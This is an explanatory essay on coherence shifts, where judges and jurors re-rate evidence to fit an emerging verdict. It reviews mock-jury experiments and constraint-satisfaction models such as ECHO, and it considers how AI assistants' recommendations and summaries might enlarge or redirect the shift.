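# Coherence shifts when judges and juries reason with AI assistants

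## What is a coherence shift, and how could an AI assistant change one?

In a coherence shift, evidence that supports the verdict a judge or juror is forming comes to seem stronger, and evidence against it comes to seem weaker. Disputed cases usually contain evidence pointing both ways, but psychologists have found that to the person deciding, it tends to look less mixed by the end than it did at the start. Courts are introducing artificial intelligence (AI) tools that recommend outcomes, summarise files and draft text, so some people now decide cases with AI output in front of them.

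In an invented case, someone steals a cash box from the office of a garden centre one evening, and prosecutors charge Parry, who works there. A customer at the far end of the car park saw a man leave by the side gate at dusk, and later picked out Parry's photograph. The gate's log shows Parry's entry code at 6.40, though other staff knew the code. Parry's neighbour remembers him being home by half past six. Early in the trial, a juror rates the customer's identification at 5 out of 10 because the light was poor and the distance long. Over the next few hours, she comes to think that Parry did it. She then rates the same identification at 8. She now feels that the customer seemed very sure and had no reason to lie. Nobody has told her anything new about the light, the distance or the customer.

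Each of her numbers is an evidence rating, a person's numerical judgment of how strong or credible one item of evidence is. Between the two ratings she developed a leaning, a provisional preference for one verdict. The move from 5 to 8 is the coherence shift. There was a matching shift on the other side of the case, where her rating of the neighbour's alibi fell from 5 to 3. *The Coherence Effect* (Simon, Stenstrom and Read, 2015) describes how support for the emerging conclusion grows stronger while support for its rival grows weaker. Holyoak and Simon had earlier found this pattern in students deciding a fictional libel suit (*Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, 1999). Much of the later evidence comes from mock jurors, research participants who decide a written or filmed case as a juror would. A fact-finder is the judge or juror who decides what happened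 in a case.

These psychologists explain the shift by constraint satisfaction, in which many linked beliefs adjust at once so that they fit together as well as possible. *A Third View of the Black Box* (Simon, 2004) applies this to law, arguing that the facts shape the conclusion and the conclusion in turn shapes how the facts are judged. Feedback strength is how much a given leaning changes the evidence ratings. If feedback is strong, a mild suspicion of Parry would be enough to raise the juror's rating from 5 to 8, but if it is weak, she could be nearly certain of his guilt and still doubt that anyone could see much across a car park at dusk.

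### Automation bias, anchoring and confirmation bias

Research on people working with AI mostly uses other concepts, and a coherence shift is easy to confuse with them.

Automation bias is following a machine's output when other available information shows that the output is wrong. Suppose the juror's AI assistant places Parry at the gate on the night of the theft, but the log in her own papers dates the entry to Tuesday, a day too early. She notices the date and means to acquit, then convicts because of the assistant's output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the bias similarly, as over-reliance on automated outputs while discounting contradictory information. Mosier and Skitka's 1996 definition, which *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* describes as still in wide use, emphasizes that people use the machine's cue as a shortcut instead of seeking out information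 and thinking it through. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of AI advice in pathology, sets out a way to measure the bias by counting the cases in which someone abandons a correct first judgment for a wrong output.

So automation bias requires a machine and a mistake, but a coherence shift requires neither. The juror's rating of the identification rose from 5 to 8 without an assistant, and Parry may well be guilty. Automation bias can also occur without a coherence shift, since she might follow an assistant's mistaken recommendation when she votes and still rate the identification a 5.

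*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) quotes Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to remain aware of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output. A juror who had re-rated the evidence after reading a recommendation could be fully alert to that danger and still see no sign of it in herself, because she would think she was relying on the customer.

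Anchoring is the pull of a value seen earlier on a later estimate. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), which examines how people evaluate AI suggestions, describes it as relying too heavily on an initial suggestion. If the assistant scores the identification at 9 out of 10, and a juror who would have said 5 now says 7, anchoring alone may explain the change, without any influence from the juror's view about guilt. To tell anchoring from a coherence shift, the assistant could also show a 9 for the neighbour's alibi, which is evidence for the defence. Anchoring should then raise the juror's rating of the alibi, while a coherence shift toward guilt should lower it.

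Confirmation bias is harder to separate from a coherence shift. It means seeking or interpreting information in ways that favour one's existing beliefs, as when a juror who arrives convinced that staff commit most thefts from shops questions the neighbour's memory but not the customer's. Simon and Read (2023), in *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, treat this as one product of the same process that causes coherence shifts. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Modeling the incoherence of coherence based reasoning* (2016) similarly describes the process as a rolling, recursive confirmation bias, in which reasoning starts out fairly unbiased and becomes more biased as confidence in one outcome grows.

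Confirmation bias and coherence shifts still differ in which beliefs can change. *Belief-Consistent Information Processing or Coherence-Based Reasoning* (Oeberst, Mischkowski and Imhoff, 2025) describes confirmation bias as running one way, from a prior belief to the new information. People can also reach coherence by changing the belief, or by partly changing both the belief and their reading of the information. The juror in Parry's case started with no view of him. The evidence gave her a leaning, which then changed how she read the evidence. If the neighbour had produced a time-stamped photograph of Parry in his kitchen, her leaning might have reversed and lowered her rating of the identification to a 3. Confirmation bias is also the broader term in one respect, because it covers how people search for information (for example, asking to see the gate log again but never asking about the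 neighbour's phone), whereas experiments on coherence shifts typically track how people rate items they already have. Oeberst and colleagues note that most research on confirmation bias has measured either the biased reading of new information or the change in the belief. Few studies can therefore show how much each one changed.

### Where an assistant enters the case

The most direct kind of help is a recommended outcome. In Parry's trial, that would be a statement such as "the evidence supports conviction". In a bail or sentencing hearing, it is more often a risk score, a statistical estimate of a defendant's chance of reoffending or missing court. Either could give the fact-finder a leaning before they have formed one themselves.

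A summary of the record can affect the juror earlier and less visibly. If it reports that a customer identified Parry but omits the dusk and the car park, the juror's first rating may be a 7, before she favours any verdict. A summary also puts the evidence in a sequence, which can change a judgment by itself. Psychologists call this an order effect, and they call it primacy when early items gain weight and recency when late ones do. A summary that opens with the identification could make the juror lean toward guilt by the time she reaches the neighbour.

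A fact-finder usually has some view of the case before drafting an opinion or discussing the case with an AI assistant. A large language model is an AI system, trained on text, that can summarise, draft and converse. It can turn a judge's tentative opinion into several pages of fluent reasons. It can also answer her questions about the file, and her questions will partly reflect what she already suspects.

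Courts have begun to use such tools. In the United States, judges see risk scores when they decide on pretrial release and sentencing (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026, *Man and Machine*). In June 2026 the UK government announced that it would develop AI legal assistants for "research and case analysis" in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales (*AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*). It said it would test them in controlled settings first.

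The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of October 2026 sets out the senior judges' policy that AI will support judicial decision-making and not replace it. The policy leaves the decision to a person but doesn't address how AI might affect the way that person sees the evidence. Oisin Suttle, a legal scholar at Maynooth University, said in an interview for Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* that a model that does only research and case analysis is still "shaping the decisions that human decision-makers make". This is only his opinion, since his experiment tested AI systems in the role of judge and included no human judges. In the Crown Court, a jury normally decides guilt, so a judge's AI assistant would affect the verdict mainly indirectly, for instance through the judge's summing-up.

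### Direction and size

An assistant could change the direction of a coherence shift, which is the verdict the ratings move toward, or its size, which is how far they move.

Experiments without AI suggest how the direction of a coherence shift might change. Simon and colleagues asked participants to judge whether a student had cheated in an exam, and told half of them that a drunk driver had killed the student's brother. Although his death had no bearing on whether she had cheated, participants who knew of it judged her more likely to be innocent and read the facts of the case more favourably to her. When the researchers instead told participants that cheating was rampant and was hurting other students, both the verdicts and the readings of the evidence moved the opposite way.

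An AI recommendation to acquit Parry might work similarly, by making a juror lean toward acquittal, with her ratings of the evidence then shifting to match. Unlike a family tragedy, a recommendation from an accurate system carries some information about guilt, so she could reasonably give it weight in her verdict. But it gives her no information about how dark the car park was.

An assistant can change the size of a shift without changing the verdict. If the juror already suspects Parry and the assistant agrees, she may lean more firmly towards guilt or reach that leaning sooner, and her 5 could rise to 9 instead of 8. An assistant that laid out the weaknesses in the identification might hold it at 6. The difference matters even if she convicts in every version, because Simon and Read report that people whose ratings moved further were also more confident in their conclusions. A more confident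 juror is presumably harder to persuade in the jury room, and a more confident judge has less reason to go back to the file.

### Why the verdict alone is not enough

The table shows the juror's ratings in four versions of the trial. All the numbers are invented. The last column is the average movement of her three ratings toward whichever verdict she reached, so a fall in the alibi rating counts as movement toward guilt.

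| Version of the trial | Identification | Gate log | Alibi | Verdict | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First ratings, before any leaning | 5 | 6 | 5 | none yet | none yet |
| No assistant | 8 | 7 | 3 | guilty | 2 toward guilt |
| Assistant recommends acquittal, juror re-rates the evidence | 2 | 5 | 7 | not guilty | 2 toward acquittal |
| Assistant recommends acquittal, juror simply defers | 5 | 6 | 5 | not guilty | 0 |
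| Assistant recommends conviction | 9 | 8 | 2 | guilty | 3 toward guilt |

Two of the assistants turned a conviction into an acquittal, so a researcher who recorded only verdicts would conclude that they had the same effect. But the coherence shift reversed and kept its size with one assistant, and disappeared with the other. The researcher would also conclude that the assistant recommending conviction had no effect, although it made the shift 50% larger. Verdicts alone therefore don't show how large the shift is or how an assistant changed it.

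To test whether an assistant changes a coherence shift, researchers would need evidence ratings from before and after the decision, both from people with the assistant and from comparable people without it. Simon and Read describe the usual procedure, in which participants first rate each item in an isolated vignette and later rate it again as part of the case. The experimenters write the items to be nearly independent of one another. Otherwise a higher rating might be sound inference. For example, if the gate log did place Parry at the scene, it would be reasonable to trust the customer a little more. Some experimenters also ask for an intermediate judgment, a rating of guilt before participants have seen all the evidence, to detect the leaning as it forms.

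If jurors read an AI assistant's summary before they rate anything, their starting ratings will already include any shift the summary caused, and a juror who then goes from 7 to 8 will seem to have barely moved. Group averages can also mislead. Suppose half of a hundred jurors follow the table's first guilty pattern and half follow its first acquittal pattern. Their average rating of the identification starts and ends at 5, although every juror has moved three points. Researchers therefore have to measure how far each juror moved toward their own verdict.

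Most research on AI in court lacks this kind of data. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi define the effect of algorithmic advice as the difference between the decisions judges make with the advice and those they make alone, and their review finds at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far. The judges' reading of the evidence could have changed a lot or hardly at all in those cases, and their decisions would not show which.

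## How was the coherence shift found in legal experiments, and how large is it?

In the experiments that established the coherence shift, participants rated the evidence before and after the verdict. On average, their ratings moved toward the verdict by roughly a tenth of the length of the scale. These experiments did not involve AI.

### A libel suit over an internet message

Holyoak and Simon asked 54 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, to play the judge in a civil case. In the case, a software company called Quest is in financial trouble. Jack Smith, an investor in Quest, posts a gloomy message about its prospects on an electronic bulletin board, the share price collapses and Quest goes bankrupt. It then emerges that Quest had been secretly developing a product that might have saved it, and the company sues Smith for libel.

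The two sides disagree on six points. Three are mainly factual: whether the message was well founded, whether it caused the collapse, and whether Smith acted out of spite. The fourth is whether he broke a company rule about notifying management first. The last two, on policy and law, are whether society should regulate speech on the internet and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

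The students first rated similar claims in isolated vignettes, on a scale from −5 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). After reading the case and giving a verdict, they rated the claims again as arguments in the lawsuit. The researchers then turned each student's ratings into one score, averaged over the six points, with positive numbers favouring Quest and negative numbers favouring Smith.

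Excluding six students who changed their minds along the way, 26 decided for Quest and 22 for Smith. In the vignettes, students who later sided with Quest had averaged 0.37 and those who later sided with Smith −0.20, a difference just short of statistical significance. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. Each group had moved a little over one point toward its own verdict, widening the gap from about 0.6 to 3. Although the students split almost evenly, three quarters of them rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

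These averages could have shifted even if each student had changed their mind about only one point, with one persuaded by the argument about spite and another by the argument about free speech. To check, Holyoak and Simon looked at the 21 correlations among the six points and the verdict. Only two were significantly positive before the case, and 20 were afterwards. The ratings of the newspaper and telephone comparisons also became linked. At first, students mildly agreed with both, and those who agreed more with one didn't tend to agree less with the other. By the end, the correlation between the two ratings was −0.65, so students who accepted one comparison tended to reject the other.

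Students who later sided with Quest had already been more willing than future Smith supporters to say that the law should regulate communication over the internet (1.96 versus −1.09). Holyoak and Simon suggest that this one opinion started the whole shift for some students.

### Does the verdict really change the ratings?

The results so far could have an ordinary explanation. A student might read the case, find Quest's arguments better than expected, rate them higher for that reason and decide for Quest. The evidence would then influence the verdict, but the verdict wouldn't influence how the student rated the evidence. Sorting students by verdict after the fact can't rule this out.

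Holyoak and Simon therefore ran another experiment in which they changed one fact about the case to see how the rest changed. Half of the 64 students read that Smith had a history of honest, constructive criticism of companies he invested in, and the other half read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. This bears directly on his motive, and 28% of students decided for Quest when Smith had a good record, compared with 78% when he had a bad one. But the ratings of the other points also moved, from near zero in both groups to −0.71 when his record was good and 0.93 when it was bad.

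Smith's record of libel could itself be a reason to trust him less in general, including when he says that his message was true. Holyoak and Simon tested this possibility by comparing statistical models of the results. A model in which the record directly affected only the judgment of his motive, and affected the other points through the verdict, fitted better than models in which it directly damaged his credibility. This supports a coherence shift but is not decisive, because the comparison rests on 64 students. Also, the two points on which Smith's honesty has no bearing, internet regulation and the newspaper comparison, did not differ significantly between the groups when the researchers tested each one alone.

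A cleaner test is to assign people a conclusion, so that it can't result from their own reading of the evidence. Simon, Snow and Read (2004), in *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, assigned participants a verdict in a factually complex case and found that this strongly affected how they evaluated the evidence. Engel and Glöckner (2012), in *Role-Induced Bias in Court*, describe what appears to be the same experiment. Participants imagined that they were law students working for a retired judge who arbitrated labour disputes. The judge had already reached a decision, and the participants expected to help draft the opinion.

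Simon, Snow and Read also varied the strength of the evidence and the standard of proof, which is how sure a fact-finder must be before deciding against the defendant. Both affected how many participants chose each verdict, but the pattern of coherence shifts stayed the same. So a stricter standard apparently changes what people decide without making them evaluate the evidence more evenly. When participants changed their preferred verdict partway through, their evaluations of the facts shifted to fit the new preference.

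Engel and Glöckner tested whether people could set aside an assigned role when they had a financial reason to do so. They gave 149 students in Bonn a version of a case that Simon, Snow and Read had used, in which a company accuses an employee, Hans, of stealing from its safe. A technician is at least 95% sure he saw Hans hurrying out of the accountant's office, but someone saw Hans shortly after the theft in a place that would have been hard to reach so quickly. Half of the students acted as interns for the prosecution and half for the defence, and they spent 20 minutes outlining a pleading. They then predicted how a real German court had decided the case, and earned a €5 bonus if they were right.

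The prosecution interns predicted a conviction 64% of the time and the defence interns 50% of the time. Engel and Glöckner repeated the experiment with 92 students and a €100 bonus, which they paid in one case in ten. The gap was about the same (56% against 40%), although it was only marginally significant with the smaller sample. Loyalty to one's side is a poor explanation for the gap, because by then it could only cost the students money.

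Besides predictions of the verdict, Engel and Glöckner collected ratings of the evidence on a scale from −500 to 500. These ratings changed mostly because people marked down the other side's evidence. In the €5 experiment, the prosecution interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for innocence by 125 points and raised their ratings of the evidence for guilt by only 10. The defence interns lowered their ratings of the evidence for guilt by 55 points and of the evidence for innocence by 16.

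Once Engel and Glöckner took these changes into account, the students' roles no longer explained their predictions, so they concluded that the coherence shifts produced the biased predictions. However, the students re-rated the evidence only after predicting the verdict, so some may have adjusted their ratings to fit their prediction. The experiment gives good reason to think that taking a side changes how people rate the evidence, but weaker reason to think that the changed ratings then drive the verdict.

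### Shifts before a decision

Both an assigned role and a verdict commit people to a side. Leon Festinger, the psychologist who developed the theory of cognitive dissonance, held that people adjust their beliefs to fit a choice only after they commit to it. If coherence shifts worked this way, they would be harmless rationalisation, since people would have weighed the evidence impartially before deciding.

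Holyoak and Simon had some evidence against this. They had told 30 of their students to wait for another judge's ruling before deciding, and asked for an extra set of ratings during the wait. Most of the shift had already happened by then. But they had first asked these students which way they were leaning, and saying "Quest" out loud might have felt like a decision.

Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) tested this with the same libel suit in *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*. They told 50 students to hold off deciding because a prominent judge would soon rule on a very similar case and it would be embarrassing to contradict him. Half of the students stated a leaning before rating the arguments and half rated the arguments first, but the order made no difference. The gap in ratings between eventual Quest and Smith supporters was 0.80 in the vignettes, 2.23 during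 the wait and 2.55 after the verdict, so about four fifths of the growth came before the decision.

Students who know they will have to play the judge might still make up their minds in private. The researchers therefore also tested students who did not expect to judge the case. They told 125 new students that the experiment was about memory and asked them to memorise the arguments. In a further experiment with 166 students, some expected to explain the arguments to another student, some expected another student to explain the case to them, and the rest expected to decide it. In both experiments, the students who had not been given the judge's role learned that they would have to reach a verdict only after they had rated the arguments.

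Among the memorisers, the gap between the two camps' ratings still grew from 0.77 to 2.18 before anyone mentioned a verdict. In the experiment with 166 students, it grew from 0.32 to 2.03, and students who expected to decide the case shifted no more than the others. A control group of 25 students who answered the vignette questions twice without ever reading the case showed no shift.

Some of these students probably took sides as they read, as people tend to do with lawsuits. But the shift didn't require them to commit to a verdict, or even to expect to give one. Presumably a judge who reads a file just to get familiar with it can also come away with a view of the evidence that already favors one side.

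### From lawyers' arguments to trial evidence

*Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning* (Read, Snow and Simon, 2003) used a murder case instead of opinions about internet regulation, which are not evidence in the sense that a fingerprint is. Its 334 participants, recruited online, were aged 18 to 69. In the case, an employee called Tim O'Reilly is accused of killing a security guard at his company. Participants first read vignettes, in which they judged whether a woman had correctly identified the man who left flowers on a colleague's desk. Later, in the murder case, they judged whether a technician had correctly identified O'Reilly leaving the bookkeeper's office.

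About 36% convicted. The evidence ratings moved toward guilt among those who convicted and toward innocence among those who acquitted. General beliefs, such as whether people can usually recognise someone they have seen once or twice before, shifted in the same way, but less. The juror in Parry's case might come to trust eyewitnesses in general a little more because she thinks Parry did it.

Carbone (2015), in *It Must Have Been Him*, a doctoral dissertation at Florida International University, found a weakness in the earlier designs. Every participant had seen the same items supporting the same sides. If some people find evidence of motive compelling and the prosecution has that evidence, they will drift toward guilt. The result will look like a coherence shift even if the verdict has no influence on how they read the other evidence.

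Carbone randomized the evidence in a murder case read by 306 students acting as mock jurors. The evidence consisted of shoe prints, an eyewitness, fingerprints, a polygraph test, a motive and traffic camera footage. For each student, three of these items, chosen at random, pointed to guilt and the other three to innocence. One student might read that the eyewitness saw the defendant commit the murder, and another that the eyewitness saw someone else. The order of the items was also random.

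The shift still appeared. On a scale from −7 (strongly implies not guilty) to 7 (strongly implies guilty), students who went on to convict rated the items at 0.47 in the vignettes, 1.50 midway through the case and 1.85 after the verdict. Among students who acquitted, ratings fell from −0.76 to −1.51 and were −1.46 after the verdict. These figures exclude 46 students who switched sides after the midway ratings. Ratings rose from −0.45 to 0.33 among those who switched to guilty, but barely changed among those who switched to not guilty. This only partly matches what Simon, Snow and Read found when people changed their preference. In Holyoak and Simon's first experiment, three of the six switchers also ended up with ratings that didn't fit their new verdict.

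After the midway ratings, Carbone showed everyone the same phone records and questionable alibi, which he had written to be ambiguous. Students leaning toward guilt rated them at 2.20 on average, and students leaning toward innocence at −0.84. About half of this difference was there from the start. When similar items had appeared in the vignettes, students who went on to convict had rated them at 1.00, and those who went on to acquit at −0.55.

 

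Carbone asked the students to recall their original vignette ratings. Those who had convicted remembered an average of 1.66, close to their current 1.85, but their original average was 0.47. Those who had acquitted remembered an average of −1.31 instead of about −0.73. People who think they always saw the evidence as they do now have little reason to suspect that their view has changed. Holyoak and Simon had found a similar but smaller distortion in memory.

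Carbone also tested two instructions that might have affected the shift. He asked some students to write down the flaws the opposing lawyer would see in each item, and he warned some that they would have to justify their decision. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on the evidence ratings or the verdicts.

### How large the shift is

The table compares the experiments using the group averages the researchers report. Movement is the average change in ratings, from the vignettes to the end of the experiment, toward the verdict each person reached. For Engel and Glöckner, it is the change toward the side each person had to represent.

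| Experiment | People analysed | Scale | Movement | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holyoak and Simon, libel suit | 48 students | −5 to 5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Holyoak and Simon, a week between vignettes and case | 19 students | −5 to 5 | 1.0 | 10% |
| Simon and colleagues (2001), decision delayed | 47 students | −5 to 5 | 0.9 | 9% |
| Simon and colleagues (2001), memory task first | 120 students | −5 to 5 | 1.0 | 10% |
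| Simon and colleagues (2001), mixed tasks first | 157 students | −5 to 5 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Carbone, shuffled evidence | about 250 students | −7 to 7 | 1.0 | 7% |
| Engel and Glöckner, €5 bonus | 149 students | −500 to 500 | 43 | 4% |
| Engel and Glöckner, €100 bonus | 92 students | −500 to 500 | 34 | 3% |

The figures for assigned roles are lower partly because many people never came to agree with the side they represented. Half of the defence interns in the €5 experiment still predicted a conviction.

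The invented juror in Parry's case moved by an average of two points on a ten-point scale, about twice as far as a typical participant. But individuals vary a lot. The students in Carbone's study who convicted moved an average of 1.34 points toward guilt by his own calculation, with a standard deviation of 1.80, so a fair number of them hardly moved or even moved the other way.

A shift of a tenth of the scale is small for a single item, but the items tend to move together. If six pieces of evidence each look slightly more incriminating than before, an evenly balanced case no longer feels balanced. This would help explain why people were so confident about a lawsuit on which they were evenly divided.

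Psychologists often measure the size of an effect with partial eta squared, the share of the variation in ratings associated with the effect after setting other effects aside. Carbone reports a value of 0.91 for his main result, which would be enormous, but his test statistic, an F of 48.03 with 2 and 472 degrees of freedom, implies (2 × 48.03) / (2 × 48.03 + 472), or about 0.17. The same formula gives about 0.45 for Holyoak and Simon's first experiment and 0.38 for the evidence ratings in the O'Reilly case. Carbone's effect may be smaller partly because shuffling the evidence removed some movement that wasn't due to coherence, although his case and scale were also different.

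### Judges, lawyers and juries

Apart from the adults whom Read and colleagues recruited online, the people in these experiments were nearly all students, and they read a few pages alone. Carbone also recruited nine public defenders, who represent defendants who can't afford a lawyer, and found no significant shift among them. Their ratings of the six main items went from −1.83 in the vignettes to −1.63 midway and −2.10 at the end.

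The public defenders' results don't show that experience protects lawyers from the shift. If public defenders shifted as much as the students who acquitted, a sample of nine would have only about a one in seven chance of detecting it. The nine also strongly favoured the defence before they read anything about the case, and eight of them thought the defendant not guilty, so they may have had less room to shift.

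The only sitting judges in these experiments are four members of a criminal chamber in Oldenburg. Engel and Glöckner asked them to decide the case against Hans so that there would be a real ruling to predict. Three would have convicted him and one would have acquitted him. The judges did not rate the evidence.

The mock jurors also did not deliberate. Deliberation might shrink the shift, because a juror who rates an identification at 8 may have to argue with one who rates it at 2. It might also enlarge the shift if most jurors already lean the same way and keep giving each other reasons. Real trials last for days and include live witnesses and cross-examination. The shift has appeared in enough different tasks that judges and jurors probably show it too, but there is no good reason to expect the same size in a courtroom.

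### Does the shift fade?

In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008) measured how long shifts last, though in job choices rather than legal cases. They asked 28 students to rate features such as a short commute or a private office, then to choose between two job offers with different mixes of these features. Right after choosing, the students rated the features of their chosen job more favourably than before and those of the rejected job less favourably. A week later, the ratings were about where they had started. In a second experiment, with 82 students and two choices each, the shift had gone within 15 minutes in all but one of the four groups, the students who had picked a better-paid job with a long commute and a cubicle.

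This is good evidence that shifts can be short-lived, but it may not carry over to trials. Before the final ratings, the researchers told the students that the job offers no longer existed, then asked them about commutes and offices in general. A judge who still has to write her reasons, by contrast, is thinking about the same witness in the same case. The researchers expect shifts to last longer when people keep returning to a decision.

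Holyoak and Simon's smallest experiment offers weak evidence that some effect does last in a legal case. A week after giving their verdicts, 18 students tried to recall their original ratings. Those who had decided for Quest remembered them almost perfectly. Those who had decided for Smith remembered an average of −1.32, but their actual average was −0.30. With so few students, the difference between the two groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.07), and it reflects how they remembered their ratings, not how strong the arguments still seemed to them.

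The shift fades too late to matter for a juror who votes at the end of the trial. Fading could matter for a judge who puts the file away and decides weeks later, since she might then see the evidence more as she first did. But if she has to reread the whole case to decide it, the shift could form again.

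## What produces the shift, and is it an error?

If the shift comes from constraint satisfaction, in which linked beliefs adjust to fit one another, then an AI assistant's advice supporting one conclusion can also change how judges and jurors rate evidence that the assistant never mentioned.

Some re-rating is sound, but it can also lead a juror to count the same evidence twice.

### How linked beliefs settle

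Simon and Read illustrate the process with a reader who sees three smudged letters. The first and last could each be a B or a D, and the middle one could be an E or an F. That allows eight combinations, but most readers see "bed" at once. The letters suggest the word, and the word then makes the marks look like a B, an E and a D. This ability is useful, although it works by making the reader see a clear B where the ink is ambiguous.

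In their account, each belief is a node in a network, and its activation is how strongly the person holds it. A positive link joins two beliefs that go together, so that each strengthens the other, while beliefs that conflict are joined by a negative link and weaken each other. Two beliefs can go together just because they favour the same conclusion. In this trial, the customer's eyesight and the security of Parry's entry code both bear on his guilt, so a change in what someone believes about one can change what they believe about the other, even though the two are otherwise unrelated. Activation passes along all the links at once, repeatedly, until the activations stop changing.

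Simon and Read expect firmly held beliefs to shift less than doubtful ones. The juror won't start to doubt that the log shows Parry's code, since she can read it. She could much more easily revise her view of how well a stranger could see across a car park at dusk.

*Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction* (Thagard and Verbeurgt, 1997) defines the problem exactly. It starts with a set of elements, such as propositions, and puts a positive constraint between any two that fit together and a negative constraint between any two that conflict. Each constraint has a weight. The task is to divide the elements into accepted and rejected. A division satisfies a positive constraint if it puts both elements on the same side, and a negative constraint if it separates them. The most coherent division is the one whose satisfied constraints have the greatest total weight.

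Parry's case needs only five elements: the customer picked the right man, Parry used his code that evening, the neighbour is right about the time, Parry is guilty, and Parry is innocent. The first two each fit with guilt, the neighbour's account fits with innocence, and guilt conflicts with innocence, which makes four constraints. Accepting guilt, the identification and the code while rejecting the other two elements satisfies all four constraints. So does accepting innocence and the neighbour's account while rejecting the other three. Both stories are fully coherent, so coherence alone cannot show which one happened.

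Thagard and Verbeurgt deal with this by giving priority to observations. A witness's report of what they saw has some acceptability on its own, though the fact-finder may still reject it if it fits badly with everything else. In this small version of the case, that favours guilt, because two reports support guilt and only one supports innocence.

A juror could check all 32 possible divisions of five elements, but a hundred elements allow more than a million trillion trillion. Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the best division is NP-hard, and most computer scientists believe that no efficient method solves every case of such a problem. Repeated updating in a network usually finds a good division quickly, but it can stop at one that is better only than similar divisions. If people's beliefs settle in a similar way, a juror could feel that everything fits and still have missed an account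 that fits better.

### The ECHO model

ECHO is a computer program that the philosopher Paul Thagard wrote to settle networks of this kind. Thagard (1997), in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence*, gives the rule by which it updates each node j on every cycle:

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − d) + netⱼ(max − aⱼ(t)), if netⱼ is above zero

aⱼ(t+1) = aⱼ(t)(1 − d) + netⱼ(aⱼ(t) − min), otherwise

netⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼaᵢ(t)

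Here aⱼ(t) is the activation of node j at cycle t, which ranges from min (−1, complete rejection) to max (1, complete acceptance). The decay d is the share of its activation that a node loses on each cycle, normally 0.05, so a belief without support fades toward zero. The weight wᵢⱼ of the link between nodes i and j is normally 0.04 if they fit together and −0.06 if they conflict. The sum Σᵢ covers every node i linked to j, so netⱼ is the total input to node j. The brackets containing max and min reduce the effect of this input near the ends of the scale, so a belief that someone already accepts almost completely gains little from further support.

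ECHO gives observations priority through a special node with a fixed activation of 1 and a positive link to every item of evidence. An item with no other links receives an input of 0.04 and settles at an activation of about 0.44, where its gain on each cycle equals its decay. This is roughly equivalent to rating an item in an isolated vignette.

Applying the rule to Parry's case produces a coherence shift. The identification and the log are linked to guilt, the alibi is linked to innocence, and guilt and innocence are negatively linked to each other. With Thagard's usual weights, guilt settles at 0.55 and innocence at −0.26. The identification and the log each rise from 0.44 to 0.55, while the alibi falls from 0.44 to 0.37. All three items would have had the same strength in isolation, so the alibi lost strength only because guilt had one more item supporting it.

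Networks like this reproduce people's judgments fairly well. Simon and Read built one for the case of the student accused of cheating, with nodes for the facts, the conclusions and feelings such as sympathy. The correlation between the network's final activations and participants' average ratings was 0.68, so the network accounted for a little under half of the variation in those averages. Simon and Read invite others to fit the model to more data and test it against rival models. The experiments are good evidence that people's conclusions affect how they rate evidence, but much weaker evidence that the mind uses something like ECHO's rule to do this.

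### Adding an assistant

A model simpler than ECHO makes the effect of an assistant easier to follow. The model's numbers are illustrative and do not estimate how real jurors behave.

Suppose a case has four items of evidence with initial ratings of 0.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.2, where positive numbers point to guilt and negative numbers to innocence. Their average is 0.05, so the case is close but tilts slightly toward guilt. Call an item's initial rating b and the juror's leaning v. Each final rating is

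b + 0.5v

The 0.5 is the feedback strength. The leaning, in turn, is the average of the final ratings plus a push from the assistant, r. The average final rating is 0.05 + 0.5v, so

v = 0.05 + 0.5v + r

which gives v = 2(0.05 + r).

The leaning and the ratings are defined in terms of each other, and the juror can work out both in steps. Without an assistant, she starts with a leaning of 0.05, the average of her initial ratings. That raises every rating by 0.025, so the average and her leaning both become 0.075. The ratings rise again by half as much, and each further increase is half the previous one, so the leaning approaches 0.1.

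| | No assistant (r = 0) | Assistant favours conviction (r = 0.1) | Assistant favours acquittal (r = −0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Item starting at 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Item starting at 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Each item starting at −0.2 | −0.15 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| Movement of every item | 0.05 | 0.15 | −0.05 |

The assistant in this example recommends an outcome without commenting on any of the four items, yet all four ratings change. When it recommends conviction, every item shifts three times as far toward guilt as it would have without the assistant, and the two defence items lose most of their force. When it recommends acquittal, the shift is as large as it was without the assistant, but toward acquittal.

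Feedback strength is 0.5 in all three columns, so the assistant enlarged the shift by strengthening the juror's leaning, not by making her more inclined to read the evidence in light of it. Greater feedback strength could have produced the same shift without the assistant. At a feedback strength of 0.75, the juror's leaning would be 0.2 and every rating would again move by 0.15.

Researchers who measured only the evidence ratings could not tell these two cases apart. They would also need to measure the leaning and divide the movement by it, which gives 0.15/0.3 = 0.5 for the juror with the assistant and 0.15/0.2 = 0.75 for the juror with stronger feedback. The distinction affects how to reduce the shift. Hiding the recommendation would remove a push, but it wouldn't help if the assistant had tied the evidence together more tightly, for instance by turning the file into a vivid story. Simon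 and Read predict that biased conclusions are more likely when they are presented as a story or an analogy, because these create stronger connections among the facts, but they leave this for future research to test.

### What the linear example leaves out

The linear example moves every item by the same amount, however firmly the juror holds her view of it. It also puts no limits on the ratings, so they would never settle with a feedback strength of 1 or more, whereas ECHO keeps every activation between −1 and 1.

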